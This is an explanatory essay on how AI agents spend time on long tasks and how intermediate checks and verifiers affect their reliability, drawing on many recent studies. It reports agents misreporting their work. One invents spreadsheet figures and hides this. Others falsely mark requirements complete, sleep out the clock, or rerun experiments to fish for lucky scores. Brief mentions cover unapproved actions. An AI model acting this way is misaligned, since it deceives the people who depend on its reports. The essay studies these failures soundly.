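In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford studied how people and agents produce their work, which grades of the finished product don't show. They recorded both doing the same jobs in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then converted each recording of screen activity into a sequence of steps so that they could compare a person's way of working with an agent's.

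The agents usually went through much the same stages as the people, in much the same order, but with different tools. People worked in visual programs, where they could see a slide or chart take shape. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design work, so they often produced a layout without looking at it as they worked.

The agents took 88% less time than the people and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes hid the problem. In one job, an agent had to copy amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it invented plausible amounts and delivered the finished spreadsheet without saying they were made up. A person would have had to check the spreadsheet against the bills to find out.

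Those agents date from 2025, and newer models read images far better. But newer agents still falsely report success. In SWE-CoWork, for example, they wrongly marked requirements as complete. These false reports also reduce the agents' speed advantage, because someone has to check the work. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, an agent would finish a two-hour job in about 14 minutes. If a supervisor then needed an hour to check the figures against the originals, the employer would save 46 minutes instead of 106.

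## Using time, and knowing when to stop or change approach

An agent that finishes a two-hour job in 14 minutes could use the remaining time to improve the result. Open-ended work has no obvious end, so the agent has to decide when further work is no longer worthwhile. While working, it also has to divide its time between trying ideas and developing one of them, abandon an approach that isn't working, and save its best version in case later changes make it worse. An agent can make these decisions badly even if it has every technical skill the task needs.

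### People and agents under the same time budgets

Comparisons usually start with *RE-Bench*, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released in November 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program for a graphics processor run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents worked on the same problems. The starting solution scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1.

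| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

For people, the 32-hour budget was made up of several eight-hour attempts, and only the best one counted. The agents' time was also split into attempts. Some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts instead of fewer two-hour ones, so they gained more from starting again than from continuing.

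The agents were built on models that are long out of date, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. No one appears to have published a rerun with people and current models under the same budgets, so the present gap is unknown, though it may well have closed on problems of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks that a program can score, including speeding up the training of a small language model. Current agents also gain much more from long runs than the older ones did.

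### What more time is worth

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could test their work on the examples provided, but not on the hidden cases that decided the score. In one task, the agent designs an electric aircraft and can make 12 test flights before a private simulator flies the design in 34 unseen conditions. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result.

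Six of the models also attempted every task under shorter limits. For an eight-hour task, 1/128 of the limit is less than four minutes. Five of them scored as follows:

| Model | 1/128 of the limit | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
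| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 12.4% |

Every model did better with more time, but some gained more than others. Astra was ahead of Fable 5.2 at the short limits and ten points behind at the full one, so an employer who compared them on half-hour jobs would choose the wrong one for a full day's work. In RE-Bench, agents likewise led people at short limits and fell behind at longer ones. OWE-Bench has no human baseline, so we can't tell from it whether people would still gain more from extra time than the best agents do.

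The models also differed in when they stopped. The two GPT models worked almost to the time limit, however long it was. Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of the allowed time and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, whether the limit was minutes or hours. Opus apparently planned around the deadline as well as the needs of the task.

To test this, Cole and colleagues told Opus different time limits and kept everything else the same. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours than with four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the longer limit, it used its test flights more slowly, making the last one after a median of 79 minutes instead of 51. With 16 hours, it worked for an average of 8.9 hours, compared with 2.5 when it had eight, and gained another 10.8 points. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or 16, and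 scored the same. Opus may therefore do worse work under a tight deadline, even when it has enough time.

### One long run or two short ones

If longer runs help and agents can tell which of their attempts is better, an employer could let an agent work for eight hours, or run it twice for four hours and keep the better result. Cole and colleagues compared these options on five tasks, using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents given two half-length runs submitted whichever result did better on the examples provided.

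The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the attempt chosen from two half-length ones. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing between the two attempts recovered only 4.0. Splitting the time helps only when the gain from choosing is larger than the loss from stopping early. Here, even a perfect choice would have recovered only 6.3 points, so better judgment wouldn't have been enough.

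The likely reason is that the second half of a long run builds on the first, while a second short run has to repeat much of the same work. On the two tasks where Cole and colleagues checked, a half-length run scored about the same as a full-length run had at its halfway point, so the shorter deadline hadn't made the agents more focused.

The advantage depended on the task. It was about 13 points when the agent was training a language model to handle longer texts, but almost nothing when the agent was filling gaps in satellite images. Returns also fell over time. On two tasks, the second quarter of a full-length run added about nine points and the last quarter added about two.

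### Working past the best version

An agent that keeps working also risks making its work worse. On the aircraft task, some agents kept going after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. Cole and colleagues graded every version agents submitted during their runs and found that the best aircraft beat the final one by an average of 4.7 points on the task's 100-point scale. Across all the tasks they checked, the difference was less than two points, so agents usually keep something close to their best version.

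Agents that keep working when they should stop may have no warning that they are making their solution worse. In another experiment, Cole and colleagues gave agents in new runs one more hour to improve 192 finished solutions. The agents improved 54% of them and made 25% worse, for an average gain of half a point. The researchers then repeated the experiment, telling agents to resubmit the original unless a change tested better. This raised the share of runs that returned the work unchanged from 3% to 18%, but it did not raise the average score. Across both versions, 92 runs ended with a worse solution, and in 80 of those the score on the provided examples had stayed level or risen.

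Overconfidence can also make an agent stop too soon. Agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. On a database task, Opus stopped about an hour early because it expected little further gain, although it hadn't tested its program on larger, unfamiliar workloads.

### Keeping to a requested time

Users can also tell an agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, did this with 222 tasks, asking for anything from about a minute to 60 hours. Models have no internal clock, but all the agents could check the time with a tool. The table gives the share of runs that ended within 5% of the request, the factor by which runs typically missed it, and how much longer an agent worked on the same task when asked for 16 times as long:

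| Agent | Within 5% | Typical miss | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from fitting a curve to each agent's runs, in which running time is proportional to the requested time raised to a power s. An agent that followed requests perfectly would have an s of 1. Astra's s was 0.90, so asking it to work 16 times as long would make it run about 12.1 times as long (16^0.90). Fable's was only 0.24, because it mostly took as long as the task needed. On open-ended work such as optimization, Fable's s rose to 0.77, so the same request would make it run about 8.5 times as long.

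An agent can finish on time without using the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra had finished a practical task on time. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 runs and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Re-checking can be useful, and the sample is small. But on nearly two thirds of all the tasks, each agent got the same score with its longest requested time as with its shortest, and it scored higher on only about a quarter.

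The results from OWE-Bench look better because its tasks always leave room for improvement. Many AgentTime tasks instead have a correct answer or a pass mark. Once an agent has answered a multiple-choice question, it usually gains nothing by working for another 15 minutes.

### Agents and people misjudge time in opposite directions

Knowing how long a task will take is different from following a requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast how long they would take, then let them work without a time limit. 83% of Sol's forecasts were too high, as were 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

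People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long a task will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, their average estimate was about 49 days.

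The two results come from very different work. Illness, other courses and a social life take students' time away from a thesis, while the agents had one task and no interruptions. An agent's overestimate of the time it needs may also be less harmful, since a manager can usually cope with a report that comes early. The overestimate becomes a problem if it leads the agent to cut the work down because it thinks it has too little time.

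People also adjust their pace to a deadline, somewhat as Opus does. In a 1966 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Eugene Gerard gave people either 5 or 15 minutes for a task that needed about 5. Those given 15 minutes also took longer on a similar task afterwards, when they could work at their own pace.

Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, because they could read the times in their records. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. An agent whose compaction summary leaves out the times could therefore misjudge how long it has been working, unless it checks a clock.

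### Why longer runs can look worse

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that longer runs produce better research. Scientists, nearly all linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit. If an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it until it judged the work complete, up to five times. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

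Lee and colleagues compared pairs of runs to see whether the longer one had met more of the conditions. They used a measure called Somers' D:

D = share of pairs in which the longer run did better − share in which it did worse

When different agents worked on the same follow-up, D was −0.32 for the conditions specific to that research, meaning that the longer run did better in about 34% of pairs, ignoring ties. When the same agent worked on different follow-ups, D was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

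OWE-Bench's finding that more time helps can still be true, because Cole and colleagues set the time limits. In *Into the Unknown*, each agent decided how long to work, and whatever led it to continue may also have affected the result. For instance, some weak agents are slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the research conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 hours and met 75%. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek would have done better by stopping after three hours.

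Comparing an agent only with itself removes that problem, but some follow-ups are still harder than others. Suppose an agent gains five points for every hour it works. It starts an easy follow-up at 70 points and stops after two hours with 80. It starts a hard one at 30 points and stops after eight hours with 70. The longer run ends with the lower score, even though every hour of work raised it.

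The extra time may also have been less useful in *Into the Unknown*, because it is harder to tell whether another day has improved a scientific argument than to measure whether a program has become faster. The comparison within agents is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm from longer runs. Researchers could test for either by randomly assigning different time limits on the same follow-ups.

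### Much effort in a weak direction

Extra time helps little if an agent spends it on an idea that isn't working. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found 34 in which the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement, but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials. It made substantial attempts to improve the method, but then wrote its paper on the poor results instead of trying another approach.

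Kirgis and colleagues studied this problem by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents began with promising ideas, similar to the authors' own. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had meant to compare three methods but ignored the other two after a quick test of the first gave some positive results. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small experiments that couldn't have shown whether those aims were achievable. They ended with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

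After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach, even though they regularly had other models review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Near the end, one spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a different harness, showed nearly all the same weaknesses on one of the questions.

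Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that their colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. Even so, an agent that leaves half its budget unspent while its own reviewer keeps rejecting the paper is using its resources badly.

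In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), agents at Epoch AI used far more computing power without getting much better results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

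Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress, and kept the best results. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Cole and colleagues also let agents choose the better of two runs, but they measured the benefit on hidden cases, so a lucky score on the provided examples couldn't count as an improvement.

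Agents can also abandon a good approach too early. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the published method during training, began to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. The method was known to work, so the implementation was more likely at fault than the idea. Hong saw a related weakness in research tasks at Epoch AI, where agents relied on their first attempts.

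People make both mistakes too. They persist with a failing course, which is known as escalation of commitment, much as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept revising weak papers. Researchers also drop ideas after a badly designed experiment. The two original papers took months of work, but there is no record of how many good ideas the researchers gave up along the way. The study therefore shows that people reached a better result with more time, but not that they are better at deciding when to change approach.

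## What intermediate checks do to the odds of success

Many long runs fail because the agent builds on a mistake that would have been easy to fix at the time. For example, the Vending-Bench agent that wrongly assumed its goods had arrived only had to look in the stockroom. An intermediate check tests part of the work before the agent builds on it. The verifier, which carries out the check, can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. An imperfect verifier can still help a great deal, but it has to catch the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

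### One check, with retries

Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability p. A verifier catches a wrong step with probability d and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability f. The agent retries the step until the verifier accepts it, then moves on.

On each attempt, the chance of a right step that passes is p(1 − f), and the chance of a wrong step that passes is (1 − p)(1 − d). The share of accepted steps that are right is therefore:

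q = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

For example, an agent might have a 100-step task and get each step right with probability p = 0.99, while a verifier rejects wrong steps with probability d = 0.9 and right steps with probability f = 0.05. Of all attempts, 94.05% are right and accepted, and 0.1% are wrong and accepted. The probability q that an accepted step is right is therefore 0.9405 / 0.9415, or about 0.9989. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from about 37% without checks to about 90%. Because the verifier accepts 94.15% of attempts, the agent needs about 106 attempts on average to complete the task, 6% more than without checks, in addition to the work of checking.

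The formula is simpler when written as odds:

odds after the check = p / (1 − p) × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

Here the check multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5. A verifier that accepts right and wrong steps equally often is useless, however strict it is, because it multiplies the odds by 1.

The calculation assumes that the agent has to obey a rejection. *VReAct* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of verification, and its software prevents the agent from continuing after a rejection. A reminder to check recent work is weaker because the agent can ignore it.

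The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A retry with the failed attempt still in the context window may do worse, since wrong drafts made many models less accurate in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If an agent gets a particular step wrong every time, a verifier that catches 90% of errors will accept a wrong attempt after ten tries on average. After several rejections in a row, the harness should therefore change the method or ask for help.

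### When the verifier misses the same mistakes

If half of all errors are undetectable to the verifier and it still catches 90% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 45%, and the chance of completing the task falls from 90% to about 56%. An employer might not notice the difference, because the share of attempts the verifier rejects would fall only from 5.9% to 5.4%.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly when every check has to accept each step:

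| Checks per step | Errors missed independently | Same half of errors always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 56% |
| 2 | 99% | 57% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 43% |

In the last column, the second check catches most of the visible errors that the first one missed. After that, nearly all the remaining errors are invisible to the verifier. Each further check still rejects 5% of the correct steps but none of the invisible errors, so a larger share of the accepted steps is wrong.

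*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the general case, in which some errors are harder for the verifier to detect than others. The errors that survive the first check are mostly the hard ones, so the second check catches a smaller share of them. In one example, half of the answers are wrong and a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 95.3%, so assuming independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but the argument for spending money on a different kind of verifier rather than running the same one again doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

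Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the handbook and thinks the $1,000 approval limit excludes tax. A second copy of the model may well misread it the same way. A program that compares the price including tax with the limit would catch the mistake, even if it were much less capable in general.

Real models tend to make the same mistakes when checking work as when producing it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the analysis allowed for lenient verifiers and for errors that fooled every model. Each judgment took place in a fresh context, so a new session alone evidently doesn't make a model an independent verifier of its own work.

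A separate critic can also adopt the agent's errors from what it reads. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes critics that see only the task requirements from critics that also see the agent's assumptions and claims. The second kind has more information, but it may not question a false assumption it gets from the agent.

Better agents may also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to detect, while stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes. In the 100-step example, if the agent's error rate halves but the share of errors the verifier misses doubles, the chance of success stays at 90%.

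People also miss the same errors as one another. In an experiment Panko published in 1999, students searched a spreadsheet for planted errors and found 63% of them alone and 83% in groups of three. If each student's misses were independent of the others', three students would together have found about 95%. The groups presumably found fewer because some errors are hard for almost everyone to see.

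### Where to put the checks

Checking every step is expensive, but leaving all the checking to the end means that one early mistake can spoil the whole run. Suppose a check costs c, measured in steps of work, and the agent gets a check after every k steps. To keep the example simple, the check is perfect, and a rejection sends the agent back to the previous check. A stretch of k steps is free of errors with probability p^k, so it takes 1/p^k attempts on average, and:

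work per finished step = (k + c) / (k × p^k)

With p = 0.99 and a check that costs as much as one step, a 100-step task takes this much work:

| Distance between checks | Total work, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 202 |
| 5 steps | 126 |
| 10 steps | 122 |
| 25 steps | 134 |
| 50 steps | 169 |
| 100 steps (only at the end) | 276 |

The extra work caused by checking only at the end grows exponentially with the length of the task. A 500-step task would take about 76,000 steps with only a final check, compared with about 608 with a check every ten steps.

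Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that the spacing between checks that minimizes total work is roughly the square root of the work per check divided by the error rate per step. In the example, that is √(1 / 0.01), or 10 steps. If each check took four times as much work, the best spacing would double to about 20 steps. Engineers use a similar formula, the Young–Daly rule, to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. In tests on GPT-6 Astra with a program doing the checks, Zhao and colleagues correctly forecast the best spacing for every amount of work per check they tried. The spacing doesn't have to be exact, since anything from 5 to 20 steps in the example keeps total work within about 6% of the minimum.

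Milestones are good places for checks when some steps are riskier than others. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that finds the most error-prone steps in a workflow and checks only those, which cut the cost of verification by 26% compared with a search-based method. Agents also have less work to redo when a rejection identifies what went wrong. In *VReAct*, each check corresponds to one level of the specification, so the agent redoes only the level that failed.

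Checks by a person are usually the most expensive kind. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. The researchers then built a model that chooses when to check based on how long people take to confirm a result, find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the work. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

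These calculations assume that the agent can return to an earlier state. It can restore an earlier version of a program, but it can't unsend an email, and it may not be able to recover a payment. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, even if the next milestone is only one step away. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong payment takes 1,000 steps of work to sort out. A check that catches 90% of such errors saves nine steps on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than nine. In CoworkerBench, a check at the end of the day could have found the unapproved offer to the advertiser, but only after the advertiser had received it.

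### A million moves without an error

Checking every step can make sense when the steps are very small and the task allows no mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

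MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt omits the earlier history, so old errors can't influence the model through the context window.

No verifier judges the answers. The system instead asks for the same move several times until one answer has k more votes than any other. If every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance of choosing the right move is:

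1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Voting therefore raises the odds to the power k. For a task of s moves and a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient lead is:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p), rounded up

With 99.9% accuracy per move and a target of 95%, the formula gives 2.4, so k rounds up to 3, the lead MAKER used. A lead of 2 would complete the puzzle without error only 35% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a lead of 3. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of 4.

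The expected number of calls is about s × k / (v × (2p − 1)), where v is the share of replies that the system doesn't discard. At 99.9% accuracy, this comes to about 3.2 million calls, not counting discarded replies. Because k grows slowly, the number of calls rises only a little faster than the number of moves. It would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

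MAKER also discards any reply that is badly formatted or reaches 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens often repeated the same reasoning, and their accuracy was only around 90%. Meyerson and colleagues discarded malformed replies instead of repairing them because bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. Discarding such replies mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

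The system made every move correctly. The hardest was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move, the model had read one pile upside down and mistaken its bottom disk for the top one. The right answer still won, but a shared mistake like this can threaten a vote even when most moves are easy.

### From the puzzle to less regular work

The obvious objection to MAKER is that the hard part was already done. The model had a complete strategy, every move was easy to isolate, and a short computer program can solve the same puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues accept. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long task, and left finding the plan to future work. In a first attempt at planning, agents also voted on how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit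 problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is still a very orderly task, so this result answers only a small part of the objection.

Voting can fail even when the plan is known. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini never completed it by voting on single moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, typically because it lost count in a long row of identical pieces. If the model is right 40% of the time on a move, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to about 23%.

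The LEAD method gives the model a little more context when the votes disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes across these overlapping predictions. LEAD solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs, using nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Different models struggled with different moves, so mixing models might also help.

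Outside puzzles, correct answers often don't match word for word, which makes votes hard to count. Two correct programs, for example, can look completely different. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts improved results by only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems. Running the programs on test cases is a better way to compare them.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided tax decisions on 40 invented cases among one to five workers, all built on models from the same family. The two intermediate arrangements were right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for one worker and 77% for five. The lead over five workers fell short of the standard Santos had set in advance, so this is only weak evidence for an ideal number of workers. More worryingly, planting a false record made every arrangement less accurate,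 especially those that divided the work most finely. The record was in the correct format, so discarding malformed replies wouldn't have removed it.

Splitting up research creates another problem, because the agents have to pass on what they learn. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few lists of numbers describe the position completely. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that each extra layer of agents loses about 45% of the findings, and that agents misunderstand one assignment in sixteen. The 45% is probably too high, because it is based on how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, and an agent may leave out a result because it is irrelevant. But even a much smaller loss would make it impractical to split a research project as finely as MAKER split the puzzle.

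### Wrong plans and unwritten requirements

The formula for checking counts a step as right if it does what the plan requires. If the plan is wrong, every step can pass and the task still fails. An agent whose plan is right 70% of the time succeeds at most 70% of the time, even if it carries out every step perfectly. If it carried out the plan with the 90% success rate from the first example, it would succeed 63% of the time. The shop agent that removed nearly all its listings would have passed a check on every removal, because each one did what the agent intended.

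One remedy is to check the plan before the agent carries it out. The system in *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) checks the specification, plan and task list before an agent writes any code, then tests the finished program. The early checks can find references to files or functions that don't exist, and designs that don't fit the rest of the software. They work less well when the quality of a plan shows only in the finished product. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that checking part of the work can't establish a quality that belongs only to the whole. For example, every paragraph of a report may be accurate even though the argument doesn't support the conclusion.

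A verifier also can't check a requirement that nobody has given it. Suppose the colleague who asked for a laptop needs it to run a particular design program but hasn't said so. The purchasing agent can then order a machine that meets every written condition and is still useless. A second verifier with the same instructions would approve it too, even if it used a very different model. Only someone who knows what the laptop is for can catch the problem, and they may not think of the design program until they see the proposed order. When an agent went far off course in the first study by Zhou and colleagues, one participant similarly said they could have explained what they meant if it had stopped earlier.

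## Who does the checking, and how well it works

Before the purchasing agent orders the laptop, it could reread its own work, or a second model could compare the order with the handbook. A program could compare the price with the approval limit, or the manager could look the order over. Each of these verifiers has different information and different weaknesses:

| Verifier | What it has to go on | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
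|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its whole context, including any false assumptions | Slips that look wrong on a second reading | Mistakes that follow from a false assumption | Extra tokens, and right answers changed to wrong ones |
| A second model | The result, and whatever the harness passes on | Unfinished work and false reports of success | Mistakes that both models make | Extra tokens |
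| A program | The outputs that someone wrote a test for | Any breach of an exact rule | Everything outside the tests | Writing good tests |
| A person | The result, and knowledge that isn't in any file | Work that passes the tests but is no use | Errors buried in long, mostly correct work | The reviewer's time |

### Agents reviewing their own work

Early results on self-review were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% and 84.3%, respectively, when the researchers stopped the process as soon as a model was right, but this requires already having the answers the model is meant to find.

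Suppose a model is right with probability p. During a review, it changes a share a of its right answers to wrong ones and a share b of its wrong answers to right ones. Its accuracy after the review is:

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This is higher than p only if b / a is greater than p / (1 − p). At 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. False alarms therefore do the most damage to models that are already accurate. The 2023 models were also easy to talk out of a right answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that they did worse after a user challenged them.

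To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it and then repair it. Early models mostly failed to notice. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gave models step-by-step solutions to short puzzles, such as putting a few words in alphabetical order, and asked them to find the first wrong step, if there was one. GPT-4 did best and was right 53% of the time. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, results improved on all five kinds of puzzle, so the models were able to repair mistakes. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues similarly found that models corrected themselves well when they had reliable outside feedback, but rarely when they relied only on their own criticism.

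Models may overlook an error partly because it is in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models could often correct their errors but didn't start to without a prompt.

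Tsui had planted those errors, and models caught real ones less often. When Tsui moved the models' own uncorrected mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only about 4% to 11% of them. Prompting a model to look again can't do much about the rest if it doesn't recognize them as mistakes.

The 14 models did not reason before answering. Reasoning models learn from text in which corrections are common. In one reasoning training set, the median example contains 170 words such as "wait" or "but", while the median in ordinary sets is zero. This training may be why reasoning helped so much in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. But wrong drafts still misled many of the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

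In long projects, recent agents often notice a problem and then fail to repair it, as when the research agents added caveats to weak papers instead of changing their method. Repair is a much bigger job here than in a sorting puzzle, where an agent that finds a wrong step redoes only that step. A research agent that finds its method doesn't work may have to throw away days of work.

### An auditor that starts fresh

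A second verifier can work without seeing the agent's history. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor, normally all built on the same model. The manager keeps a record of the task outside the executor's context. The record lists requirements, files and facts, and marks each one as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted.

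Work proceeds in up to 25 rounds. The manager compares the record with the original task, picks one unfinished part and writes a brief with criteria for accepting the result. It has no access to the computer, so it relies on the record and earlier audits. The executor starts with a fresh context and has 30 minutes to carry out the brief. The auditor, which also starts fresh, then has five minutes to inspect the files and screens with tools that can't change them. It gets the executor's report but not the history behind it. The manager marks a part as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it. The harness discards the executor's history, and the manager uses the updated record to choose the next part.

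In one task, an agent had to diagnose a fault in a data-processing system and save screenshots of particular views. It saved a screenshot of one view under another view's name. A program that only checked that the file existed would have accepted it. The auditor looked at the screenshot and found the mismatch, and the manager sent a new executor to capture the right view.

Ma and colleagues tried the system on three sets of computer tasks. WeaveBench requires both the command line and ordinary windows, Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses only the command line, and OSWorld 2.0 consists of desktop jobs that typically take a person about 1.6 hours. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

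| Tasks and model | Ordinary setup | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used, compared with ordinary setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 times |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (34 tasks), Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not given |

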